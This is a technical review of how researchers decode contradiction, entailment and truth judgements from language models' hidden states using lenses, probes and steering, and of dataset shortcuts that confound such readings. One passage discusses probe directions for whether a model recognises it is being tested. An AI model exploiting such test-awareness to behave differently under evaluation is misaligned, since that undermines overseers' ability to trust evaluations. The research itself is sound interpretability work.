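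Two explanations remain. The model may have worked out what the last source implied for the claim, or "denies" may have raised the refutation words and "confirms" the support words by association. Association is a real concern for "confirms" because "confirmed" is on the support list, though no form of "deny" is on the refutation list. A prompt in which the last source denies the opposite of the claim would separate the two explanations. For example, "The second source denies that the door is shut. Therefore, the claim that the door is open is" contains "denies" but supports the claim, so $B$ should be positive if the effect comes from association and negative if the model infers from the evidence.

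Either way, $B$ may just be an early view of the answer. When Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues let the model continue, it often called a true claim false because the last source had denied it. They conclude that the model's internal leaning agrees with its output, and that nothing is hidden in a model of this size. Having the model answer with "K" or "M" would help here too.

Only the belief prompts compare true content with false content. In the same frame, myths moved $B$ towards refutation by 0.6 to 1.0 orders of magnitude relative to true beliefs at every layer. This could be a weak sign that the layers encode whether a belief is actually true. But "myth" is on the refutation list, and texts about a well-known myth tend to call it one, so the topic alone could raise that word's probability. The myths may also have been less plausible than the true beliefs.

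With only 20 items, 18 correct is compatible with a long-run accuracy anywhere between about 70 and 97 per cent. Agreement across all nine layers is weaker evidence than it seems, because each layer's hidden state is the previous one plus an update. The researchers used a few fixed prompt frames and one model, and they did not change any hidden states to see whether the output would change accordingly.

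The paper appeared in *Neutrosophic Sets and Systems*, a journal devoted to a logic that Smarandache introduced, and it presents its results as support for that logic. Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues argue that separate degrees of truth and falsity are empirically necessary, because forcing the masses to add up to one would have hidden the joint rise that exposed the frame effect. That is a good reason to keep the raw probabilities, but doing so doesn't require any particular logic. They acknowledge that the rescaling doesn't change $B$. Their list of future work includes comparing $B$ with a plain difference between "false" and "true", with the logit lens and with a trained probe, and testing it on new items with the word lists and the measure fixed beforehand.

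### Earlier lessons from language inference

Researchers in natural language inference had the same difficulty years earlier. The task is to decide whether a premise entails a second sentence (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a large dataset for this task, by reading photo captions and writing one hypothesis of each kind for each caption.

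Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises it should have been right about a third of the time, but it labelled 67 per cent correctly because the workers' wording often indicated the label. One worker contradicted a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks by writing that she was not taking money for them. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. So were "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many captions described dogs.

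The clues had also inflated the scores of proper inference systems. Three of the best scored 85 to 87 per cent on the whole SNLI test set, but only 69 to 73 per cent on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, applied the same check to ten datasets. On six of them, their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. On one, about the roles of participants in an event, it scored 86.6 per cent, while the best published system that used both sentences scored 80.6. On a dataset about what pronouns refer to, it did no better than guessing.

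A decoding experiment can easily include the same baseline. If "false" outranks "true" after contradictory statements even with the premise removed, the lens has not detected a contradiction. For Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues' prompts, this would mean deleting the sources and measuring $B$ on "Therefore, the claim that … is" alone. Both versions end with the same claim, so $B$ would be identical, and their main comparison passes this test by design. It fails the next test, in which a shortcut uses both sentences.

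A classifier can compare two sentences without inferring anything. In SNLI, 8.8 per cent of entailed hypotheses contained only words from their premise, but only 0.2 per cent of other hypotheses did. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems had learned to treat such overlap as entailment. By that rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor". In the training set of MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more kinds of text, 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it. About half of the 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a system could handle them by learning a second shortcut based on "not".

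McCoy and colleagues' test, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. Judging by word overlap gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest. The nouns and verbs make sense in either order, so "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" are both plausible. All four systems they tested had done well on MultiNLI. On HANS, the systems were nearly perfect where overlap gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10 per cent where it didn't, when guessing would have given 50. BERT, the strongest, got 0 per cent on pairs that swapped subject and object.

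Newer models still learn this shortcut easily. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MultiNLI had accuracies of 39 and 45 per cent on the HANS pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. A training method that supplied general principles for the task raised these to 48 and 50 per cent.

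Datasets about truth also contain clues in their wording. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined TruthfulQA, which pairs questions about common misconceptions with a correct and an incorrect answer. A classifier that used only six features of the answer, including its length and number of negations, distinguished correct from incorrect answers with 68.9 per cent accuracy. Without the negation count, accuracy fell to 62.5 per cent. Negation is a clue to the correct answer in TruthfulQA, because correcting a misconception often means saying that something does not happen, but it is a clue to contradiction in SNLI. A lens that gave "false" a higher score after every "not" would therefore look like a good detector on SNLI and a bad one on TruthfulQA.

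HaluEval contains accurate and invented answers. The invented ones averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, and the six features separated them with an AUC of 0.973. For TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the clues. On the remaining 476 of 790 pairs, the AUC was 0.528, close to chance.

### Sixteen pairs about a door

A stricter test of whether a layer encodes contradiction can use only four sentences: "The door is open", "The door is not open", "The door is shut" and "The door is not shut". Each can serve as premise or statement, which gives 16 pairs. If every door is either open or shut, each premise either entails the statement, which makes the pair consistent, or contradicts it.

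| Premise | "…open" | "…not open" | "…shut" | "…not shut" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The door is open" | consistent | contradictory | contradictory | consistent |
| "The door is not open" | contradictory | consistent | consistent | contradictory |
| "The door is shut" | contradictory | consistent | consistent | contradictory |
| "The door is not shut" | consistent | contradictory | contradictory | consistent |

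Each premise and each statement appears in two consistent and two contradictory pairs, so neither sentence alone predicts whether a pair is consistent, and a hypothesis-only baseline gets 50 per cent. The number of "nots" doesn't predict it either, since half the pairs are consistent whether they contain none (four pairs), one (eight) or two (four). The premise and statement share an adjective in eight pairs, and half of those are consistent.

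The relation depends on three features together. Let $p$ be −1 if the premise contains "not" and +1 otherwise, let $s$ be the same for the statement, and let $a$ be +1 if the adjectives match and −1 if they differ. Then

$$r=p\,s\,a$$

is +1 for every consistent pair and −1 for every contradictory one. For "The door is open" and "The door is not shut", $r=(+1)(-1)(-1)=+1$. Knowing any two of the features leaves the relation at 50–50. A system that combines all three correctly is making the inference, at least for this small vocabulary.

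To use the pairs with a lens, one would measure $B$ at the end of each statement, then subtract the average for the consistent pairs from the average for the contradictory ones. If every "not" in the prompt adds 0.7 to $B$ by association, both averages rise by 0.7 and the difference stays the same, because the two sets of pairs contain eight "nots" each. A difference clearly above zero would mean that the layer responds to the relation between the sentences.

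One cue remains, because four of the consistent pairs are exact repetitions and none of the contradictory pairs are. A rule that labels identical pairs consistent and all others contradictory gets 12 of the 16 right without requiring any understanding of doors.

Deleting those four pairs would make things worse, because all the remaining pairs with a shared adjective would be contradictory. A shared adjective would then be a cue for contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues warned that removing every contradiction that contained "no" would similarly make the word a sign of the other two labels. They recommended balancing cues across labels instead.

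Paraphrasing the statements avoids exact repetition of the premises and keeps all 16 pairs. For example, every statement could begin "Anyone who looks will find the door", though phrases such as "not open" would still recur. Synonyms remove those repeated phrases too. The premises could say that a man is "alive", "not alive", "dead" or "not dead", and the statements that he is "living", "not living", "deceased" or "not deceased". A test would ideally use many such sets of opposites, and each set must cover all the possibilities. "Hot" and "cold" would not work, because a room that is not hot may not be cold either.

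A null result on these pairs would be ambiguous, because models often mishandle negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation. The models preferred the right answer 92 to 97 per cent of the time without the negation, but only 45 to 58 per cent of the time with it, when they produced sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Yet adding the negation moved the scores in the right direction in at least 95 per cent of cases.

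Zhou and colleagues traced the errors to attention in later layers, which promotes words associated with a concept even when the prompt negates it. Cutting off that attention raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent, though they chose the best layer after seeing the results. Reading an earlier layer with the logit lens raised it only to 53.6 per cent. So if a lens failed on the door pairs, we would need to know whether the model also fails to treat "not shut" as "open".

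They also applied the logit lens to the attention output in the middle layers. In more than 80 per cent of examples, that output promoted concepts that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". A lens might similarly show "open" at "not shut". That would be useful evidence of how the model processes the phrase, but "open" is an answer token, not a verdict on whether the statement is true.

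### Probes that detect the format

Trained probes can also pick up on these cues, and several studies from 2026 measure how much they do. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three datasets, each representing a different kind of reasoning (deduction, generalisation from examples, and inference to the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy, but it could equally have been identifying the dataset. One dataset had two answer options and the others had four, but the probe remained nearly perfect even without the two-option problems, so differences in vocabulary and style were enough to tell the datasets apart.

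They then used regression to remove from the hidden states whatever could be predicted from the dataset, the number of options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, which is chance for three classes, so they concluded that the separation came entirely from format.

The control can't support so strong a conclusion. Each kind of reasoning has its own dataset, so removing everything the dataset predicts also removes every average difference between the kinds of reasoning. The probe would have dropped to chance even if the model represented those differences. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove signal, and suggest a milder test that removes only what the number of options and the response length predict. The experiment does show that even 100 per cent accuracy is weak evidence when the label and the source of the text coincide. The same would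 apply to decoding a verdict if the contradictions came from one dataset and the entailments from another.

Wording can matter even if the task text is identical. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers find such a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for prompts that announce ordinary use from the average for prompts that announce a test. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of announcing ordinary use and kept the tasks the same. Two directions from the same pair of announcements, fitted on different tasks, were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the directions are the same, 0 that they are unrelated). Directions from different pairs of announcements had a cosine of only 0.37.

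Changing the wording could also reverse a finding. On four Qwen2.5 models, this sense of being tested appeared to grow with model size under one pair of announcements (correlation +0.94) and to shrink under another (−0.82). Noël estimated that adding wordings would make comparisons between models more reliable, but that adding tasks would hardly help. The Jacobian lens uses the same directions for "true" and "false" on every prompt, but the readings along them can still shift with the wording. For $B$, 20 items in each of ten frames would therefore be more informative than 200 items in one.

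### Equally accurate probes that measure different things

A reading can be perfectly accurate and still depend partly on a surface cue. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows this with a short piece of algebra. Let $T$ be 1 if a property is present and 0 if not, and let $N$ be the same for a correlated attribute that one does not want to measure. Compare the scores

$$s_1=T,\qquad s_2=T+\alpha N,\qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

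Let $T$ represent contradiction, $N$ the presence of "not", and $\alpha=0.5$. Contradictory pairs then have an $s_2$ of 1 or 1.5, and consistent pairs have 0 or 0.5. Both scores rank every contradictory pair above every consistent one, so both have an AUC of 1. But adding a "not" without changing the relation raises $s_2$ by 0.5 and leaves $s_1$ unchanged.

Klein tested how much this matters for probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The training data linked each property to an unwanted attribute in 90 per cent of examples. Klein then edited test texts to change only that attribute, for instance by replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". The table covers only probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best. It shows how far the edits moved the probes' scores, as a percentage of the average score gap between texts with and without the property.

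| Property | Unwanted attribute | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 54–83 | 25–63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42 | 11–33 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 11–22 | 6–25 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 3–12 | 2–11 |

For some restaurant probes, rewriting what a review said about the food moved the "service" score most of the way from one class to the other. Accuracy did not reliably predict which probes had this problem, and among competitive probes, its correlation with sensitivity to the unwanted attribute ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the settings.

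Negation had the weakest effect, even though it is much more common in negative reviews than in positive ones. First-person wording, which is about equally common in both, had a stronger effect. Klein concludes that probes pick up an attribute because of correlations in their own training data. Most of the systematic effect disappeared when the training data had no such correlation. The small effect of negation is somewhat reassuring for truth probes, but two other language models checked samples of the negation edits and rated 12 to 22 per cent as wrong, mostly because the edits had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact.

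A logit lens uses no labelled examples, so it can't pick up a correlation from them. Its direction for "false" could still respond to "not" because of how the two words occur together in ordinary text, and an edit like Klein's would reveal this. The door pairs already include such edits, since replacing "not open" with "shut" removes a negation and keeps the meaning. If $B$ changes as much after that replacement as it does between consistent and contradictory pairs, it mostly measures negation.

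Klein also chose better probes without edited texts by selecting for accuracy on cases where the property and the unwanted attribute disagree. This reduced sensitivity to the attribute wherever it had been a problem, and lowered AUC by at most about one percentage point on average. The equivalent for a decoded verdict is to score it separately on contradictions without a "not" and on entailments with one.

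Hidden states may still contain more than surface cues. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what a request would require of a model, such as looking something up or changing a record. They then wrote 220 requests with misleading words. In one, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a live database, but the answer is in the request. On these requests, probes on four models were 20 to 24 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier based on word counts or sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning). No one has yet published a comparable test for verdict tokens, using contradictions that sound like agreement and agreements with many words like "not" and "denies".

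## Separating entailment and contradiction from plausibility and surprise

Even when the wording is balanced, as in the sentences about a door, a decoded "false" may not show that the model related the statement to the premise. For example, "Paris is in Italy" contradicts the premise "Paris is in France", but it is also false in the world, and few texts would continue that way. The model could therefore produce "false" by comparing the statement with its general knowledge or by detecting an unlikely word.

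A statement's plausibility is different from its predictability. "My neighbour collects barometers" is plausible, but hardly anyone would predict the last word. The last word of "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" is easy to predict, even though the statement is false. A test for contradiction therefore needs statements that contradict a premise but are true or expected, and statements that follow from a premise but are absurd.

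The experiments below use trained probes, steering (adding a direction to a hidden state to change the output), or the probabilities of the model's final output. They show which confusions a lens reading would have to rule out. Because none of them ranks verdict tokens at an intermediate layer, they don't show how often those confusions occur in lens readings.

### Crossing validity with plausibility

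Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They called a conclusion plausible if it is true in the real world. Combining validity and plausibility gives four kinds of argument. The last column shows how often Qwen2.5-32B, answering without written reasoning, correctly classified each kind as valid or invalid.

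| Valid? | Conclusion plausible? | Example | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | 100.0 |
| yes | no | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. | 60.9 |
| no | yes | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | 67.5 |
| no | no | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. | 98.0 |

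The model did almost perfectly where plausibility suggests the right answer and much worse where it suggests the wrong one. (The valid arguments assume that each category has at least one member.)

The whole collection has 1,280 syllogisms. It combines all 64 possible pairs of premise types with ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, once with a plausible conclusion and once with an implausible one. To measure the influence of plausibility, Bertolazzi and colleagues defined the content effect

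$$\mathrm{CE}=\tfrac12\Big[\big(A_{v^+p^+}-A_{v^+p^-}\big)+\big(A_{v^-p^-}-A_{v^-p^+}\big)\Big],$$

where $A$ is the accuracy on one kind of argument, $v^+$ and $v^-$ stand for valid and invalid, and $p^+$ and $p^-$ for plausible and implausible. It is 0 if plausibility makes no difference and 1 if it determines every answer. For Qwen2.5-32B,

$$\mathrm{CE}=\tfrac12\big[(1.000-0.609)+(0.980-0.675)\big]\approx0.348.$$

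When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the effect fell to 0.096. Without written reasoning, all ten models in the study (4 to 32 billion parameters) had a positive content effect, from 0.063 to 0.418. Qwen2.5-7B was at the upper end and recognised only 29 per cent of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions.

However, the conclusion of an invalid argument need not contradict its premises. "Some dogs are canines" doesn't follow from the premises in the third row, but it is compatible with them. One can test for contradiction by keeping the same premises and replacing the conclusions. The premises in the second row entail "Some dogs are cats", which is absurd, and contradict "No dogs are cats", which is true. The premises in the first row entail "Some dogs are canines" and contradict "No dogs are canines", so in that row the logical relations match the facts.

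Suppose we measured the balance $B$ of refutation words against support words after each of these statements and got the following invented values.

| | Plausible statement | Implausible statement |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the premises | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Contradicts the premises | −0.5 | +1.0 |

On average, contradiction raises $B$ by 0.5 and implausibility raises it by 1.5. A researcher who tested only plausible entailments and implausible contradictions would find a difference of 2.0 and attribute all of it to contradiction.

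### Similar directions for "valid" and "true"

Bertolazzi and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token before the answer. They computed a validity direction by subtracting the average hidden state for arguments a model called invalid from the average for those it called valid. They computed a plausibility direction in the same way from a separate task, in which the models judged 1,056 conclusions as true or false without premises. They compared the two directions only in layers where adding or subtracting a direction could flip more than 75 per cent of a model's answers.

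In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the validity and plausibility directions had an average cosine of 0.53 to 0.64, although one passage of the paper gives the lower end as 0.48. The researchers also compared the validity direction with directions for two other judgements. Its cosine was 0.10 to 0.13 with the direction for whether a request is harmful, and −0.12 to −0.17 with the direction for whether one term is broader than another, which used the same words, such as "dogs" and "labradors". A shared vocabulary or two-option format was therefore not enough to produce the similarity between validity and plausibility.

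The alignment was also associated with behaviour. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in cosine was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (95 per cent interval 0.010 to 0.101). Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that training data is the cause, because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, so the data contains few valid arguments for something false.

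Part of this relation may come from grouping the arguments by the model's answers instead of the correct labels, which they did to capture the model's own judgements. If a model has a strong content effect, its answers correlate with plausibility. If all four kinds of argument were equally common, the accuracies in the first table would mean that 68 per cent of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B labels valid have plausible conclusions, compared with 33 per cent of those it labels invalid. Subtracting one group's average from the other's would then mix some plausibility into the validity direction, even if the model encoded the two separately.

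That can't be the main reason for the high cosines, though. With written reasoning, the effect of plausibility on the answers nearly vanished, yet across all the models the directions were about as similar as before. A model can therefore have similar directions for the two judgements and still distinguish between the judgements in its answers.

A more serious alternative is that both directions represent a general verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", which the model is about to express as "valid" in one task and "true" in the other. The harmfulness control is evidence against the directions representing good and bad in general, but neither control requires the model to judge whether something is correct. A grammar task with the answers "correct" and "incorrect" would test this alternative.

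### Steering the answer without steering the reasoning

Bertolazzi and colleagues then added the plausibility direction while a model was judging validity, and the validity direction while it was judging plausibility. They always steered against the model's original answer and counted how many answers flipped. Both kinds of cross-steering worked well in some late layers. In nine of the ten models, steering in at least one layer flipped more than 75 per cent of answers. In Qwen3-4B, steering in the best layer flipped about 50 per cent.

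A vector that only favoured one answer word over another would also pass this test. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes such a case. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" for all 16,384 pairs of sentences about relations between people or things. For example, it accepted that "Alice is married to Bob" entails "Alice is married to Alice". It therefore missed all 4,957 pairs labelled as contradictions.

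Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector from the difference between the model's late hidden states in its successes and its failures, and the vector corrected every one of these errors. But the successes were all entailments and the failures all contradictions, so the vector could just as well represent the choice of label. They therefore tested it on 500 entailments. The model's accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent because it now called 298 of them contradictions. Adding the vector only at the final label had the full effect, while adding it only during the written reasoning had none. They conclude that the vector changes the label without changing the reasoning.

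Bertolazzi and colleagues' cross-steering results need the same caution, because the steering also works in late layers, close to the output. They show that the two directions push the answers the same way, which could happen even if making a conclusion seem plausible doesn't change how the model evaluates the argument.

Their debiasing experiment is somewhat better evidence, since a simple preference for "valid" or "invalid" would not remove the content effect without lowering accuracy. They subtracted the average hidden state in the true-or-false task from the average in the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added it at the layer where it worked best. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect dropped from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. If that accuracy is again the average over the four kinds of argument, the model improved from about 64 to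 79 per cent where plausibility misleads and declined from 99 to 86 per cent where it helps, so the correction mostly reduced the model's reliance on plausibility. In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy rose from 86.5 to 96.7 per cent, which would be a real gain in reasoning. However, the paper's main results table gives the same 96.7 for the model with written reasoning, so one of the figures may be a mistake.

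Yuan and Vlachos also report an "error rate" for a probe that predicts whether the model's answer is right. They trained the probe on early layers and then tested it on late ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, the error rate was under 1 per cent in early layers and about 86 per cent in late ones. This rise does not show that contradiction disappears from the late layers. With two classes, reversing the output of a probe that is wrong 86 per cent of the time makes it 86 per cent accurate, so the late layers still separate the two groups, but in a different arrangement. Yuan and Vlachos describe the result as drift. To find out whether anything is lost, one would have to train a new probe on the late layers.

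The low error in early layers proves little about contradiction either. Since this model labels everything an entailment, predicting its mistakes amounts to distinguishing the contradiction templates from the entailment templates. One contradiction template is identifiable by its repeated name, as in "Alice is married to Alice". The other has the premises "A is next to B" and "B is next to C" and the conclusion "A is next to C". That conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, but it doesn't contradict them, since three people around a small table can all be next to one another. This template supplies 2,088 of the 4,957 supposed contradictions.

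### A logical subspace that carries over to new wording

Better evidence for a separate representation of validity comes from Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*. They looked for the smallest set of directions at a layer that a model needs to judge simple inferences. At every token position, they kept the part of the hidden state along these directions and replaced the rest with an average taken from neutral text:

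$$h_\ell\;\mapsto\;\mu_\ell+UU^\top(h_\ell-\mu_\ell).$$

The columns of $U$ are the directions, and $\mu_\ell$ is the average. Training adjusted $U$ until the altered model's next-token probabilities matched the original's, as with the tuned lens, so the method needs no labels marking which inferences are valid.

Each inference consists of a rule, such as "If the desk is cool, then it is pink", a fact about the desk, and a conclusion. The inferences from "cool" to "pink" and from "not pink" to "not cool" are valid, but the reverse inferences, from "pink" to "cool" and from "not cool" to "not pink", are not. As with the door pairs, no single feature determines validity, which depends on both which part of the rule the fact concerns and whether the fact affirms or denies that part. Half of the rules also have a negated second part, so counting negations doesn't identify the valid inferences.

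Keeping only two directions at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, or one at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B, was enough for the models to average 96 to 99 per cent accuracy, although their hidden states have about 4,000 dimensions. Removing only those directions lowered accuracy from 97–99 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is chance. The results were similar for new content, for inferences with nonsense words, and for three sentence patterns not used in training, such as "The set of trains is a subset of the set of bolts".

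The models had to answer "1" for valid and "2" for invalid, so the subspace might only have held the digit they were about to output. Kean and Boix-Adsera checked this with factual questions that used the same digits. Removing the subspace at the middle layers left the answers to these questions intact. But at the last layer they examined in Qwen, removing the subspace found there reduced accuracy on the factual questions to zero, and had no effect when the options were "A" and "B". So that late subspace holds the digit, while the one at layer 22 holds something the model computes before the digit.

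Because the examples use nonsense words and pink desks, plausibility can't explain these results, but it also can't interfere with them. It is still unknown whether "Some dogs are cats" would shift a hidden state along these directions, and Bertolazzi and colleagues' syllogisms would be suitable for testing this. One could also remove the subspace and ask the model whether "Some dogs are cats" is true. If validity and truth share a direction, removing it should impair that judgement too. The factual questions don't settle this, because they ask the model to choose between answers rather than judge a statement.

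The experiment concerns single inferences. On a task that chains up to three steps about invented categories, removing the subspace affected performance, and so did keeping only the subspace. Kean and Boix-Adsera have not yet compared the subspace with the Jacobian lens directions, so it isn't known whether the subspace would decode to words such as "valid".

### False, improbable and impossible

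"Paris is in Italy" is false but possible, while "The figure is a perfect square and a perfect circle" is necessarily false. Two sentences can also contradict each other even when each is possible on its own. A model might represent all three cases with the same signal that something is wrong.

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) offers some evidence that models make finer distinctions than that. It uses difference vectors between neighbouring classes of events: probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable. Rough examples, in order, would be a man drying his hair with a towel, with a flag, with the sea and with a Tuesday. The researchers projected sentences onto each vector and compared the results with people's ratings.

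The models tested included GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, according to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026). The vector from probable to improbable matched people's judgements of how likely an event is, and was less related to their other ratings. The vector from improbable to impossible was related to likelihood, but also to whether people could imagine the event and whether the sentence made sense or was grammatical. The vector from impossible to inconceivable was related to how easy a sentence was to picture and whether it mentioned physical objects or places. These models therefore represent impossibility as more than extreme improbability. But the vector from improbable to impossible partly tracks grammaticality, so it is a poor measure of logical impossibility.

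*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) studied statements that are impossible for logical or conceptual reasons. The 85 statements came from 17 philosophical cases, each with rewordings and a coherent counterpart. For example, one statement described an object that is "entirely red and not red" in the same respect, and its counterpart described an object that is red on one side and not on the other. Gemma 3 4B had to label each statement as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined.

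The model called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including 12 of the 24 direct contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements. A linear probe separated coherent statements from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on unseen cases at layer 18 (chance is 0.5). Classifiers based on words or length reached at most 0.54. The same kind of probe was better at predicting whether the model itself would call a statement coherent, at 0.92, but this figure rests on only 12 statements that the model called coherent.

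So the hidden states contain information about whether something is wrong, but the model does poorly at identifying the problem in its answers. Lee points out that every coherent statement was also a control, so the probe may have learned what distinguishes controls from the original cases. None of the four labels is meant for ordinary falsehoods, and "Paris is in Italy" would count as coherent. This experiment therefore can't show whether the model distinguishes false statements from impossible ones.

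### Premises that should make no difference

A premise can also change a truth reading in ways that logic doesn't justify. Schouten and colleagues tested how three kinds of trained probe on four language models respond to context. A premise that supports the hypothesis "Paris is in Italy" should raise the probability the probe assigns to it, a premise that contradicts it should lower that probability, and an unrelated premise should not change it. They based four error scores on expectations like these.

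The probes did respond to supporting and contradicting premises, so the hidden states reflect more than a fixed assessment of each statement's truth. But irrelevant premises also had a sizeable effect. Suppose a probe gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.60 on its own, 0.80 after a supporting premise and 0.75 after an irrelevant one. The supporting premise raises the probability by 0.20, but the irrelevant one raises it by 0.15, so only 0.05 of the increase is due to support. A lens experiment on contradiction would also need to compare the contradicting premise with an irrelevant one of similar length.

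Schouten and colleagues also intervened on the premises. When they shifted a premise's hidden states along the truth direction, related hypotheses also moved along that direction, though only partly. We would expect this from a model that takes a premise into account to the extent that it treats the premise as true. The effect is hard to explain by word association alone, because the intervention changes the premise's hidden states but not the text.

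### How closely contradiction follows surprise

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context,

$$S(w\mid C)=-\log P(w\mid C),$$

so an unlikely word has a high surprisal. Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026), in *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, asked whether it also indicates contradiction. They gave four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters a text of the form "Since [premise], therefore [hypothesis]" and averaged the surprisal of the content words in the hypothesis. They used only the probabilities of the final output and no hidden states from earlier layers.

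On SNLI, the photo-caption dataset, the AUC for telling contradictions from other pairs was 66.7 to 69.6 per cent. On simple statements about where people are, it ranged from 56.1 to 86.9 per cent depending on the model. On facts about capitals, languages and software, it was at least 98 per cent. Hypothesis length was nearly useless for identifying contradictions in all of these datasets.

The nearly perfect scores come from data in which the premise is true, so a hypothesis that contradicts it is also false. For capitals, surprisal was also highly accurate without any premise when the cutoff was higher. An example about Malta separates contradiction from falsehood. The last column gives the surprisal of the city's name.

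| Premise | Hypothesis | True in the world? | Contradicts the premise? | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | The capital of Malta is Brasília. | no | no premise | 18.1 |
| none | The capital of Malta is Valletta. | yes | no premise | 0.16 |
| The capital of Malta is Brasília. | The capital of Malta is Valletta. | yes | yes | 2.5 |
| The same, with "Since … therefore" | The capital of Malta is Valletta. | yes | yes | 12.8 |

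The false premise raises the surprisal of "Valletta", especially when "therefore" presents the hypothesis as a consequence, so contradiction has its own effect. But the largest value in the table is for a false statement that contradicts no premise. When Shi and colleagues swapped premises and hypotheses throughout the capitals data, so that the contradicted premises were false and the hypotheses true, accuracy dropped in every format, though it held up best with "Since … therefore".

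Contradictions can also be unsurprising. After "John is in the bedroom. John is in the", one Llama model gave "kitchen" the third-lowest surprisal, although it recognised the contradiction when asked about it directly. "Kitchen" had the same rank after the premise "John is not in the kitchen", probably because the premise had already mentioned the word.

A lens study can separate contradiction from surprise by comparing contradictory and consistent statements whose words are equally surprising. If the decodings still shift from "true" toward "false" after the contradictory statements, surprise does not explain the shift. The comparison would also need neutral statements. On SNLI, entailed and neutral hypotheses had similar surprisal distributions, so low surprisal does not indicate that a hypothesis follows from its premise.

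### Recovering entailment from text probabilities

There is a theoretical reason to expect the probabilities of text to contain information about entailment. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, first imagine speakers who only say what they believe and choose at random among all the sentences they take to be true. Let $p(xy)$ be the probability that a text begins with sentence $x$ followed by sentence $y$. They prove that

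$$x \text{ entails } y \iff p(xy)=p(xx).$$

In words, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when someone who has said $x$ is as likely to go on with $y$ as to repeat $x$.

A small example shows why. Suppose John has no cats, one cat or two cats, and a third of speakers hold each belief. Let $x$ be "John has at least two cats" and $y$ "John has at least one cat". Speakers may also stop at any point. Those who believe in two cats have three options each time ($x$, $y$ or stopping), those who believe in one cat have two, and the rest can only stop. Only the believers in two cats ever say $x$, so

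$$p(xx)=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac19=\tfrac1{27},\qquad p(xy)=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac19=\tfrac1{27}.$$

The two are equal, and $x$ does entail $y$. In the other direction,

$$p(yy)=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac19\right)=\tfrac{13}{108},\qquad p(yx)=\tfrac1{27}=\tfrac{4}{108}.$$

These differ because some people who say $y$ believe in only one cat and would never add $x$.

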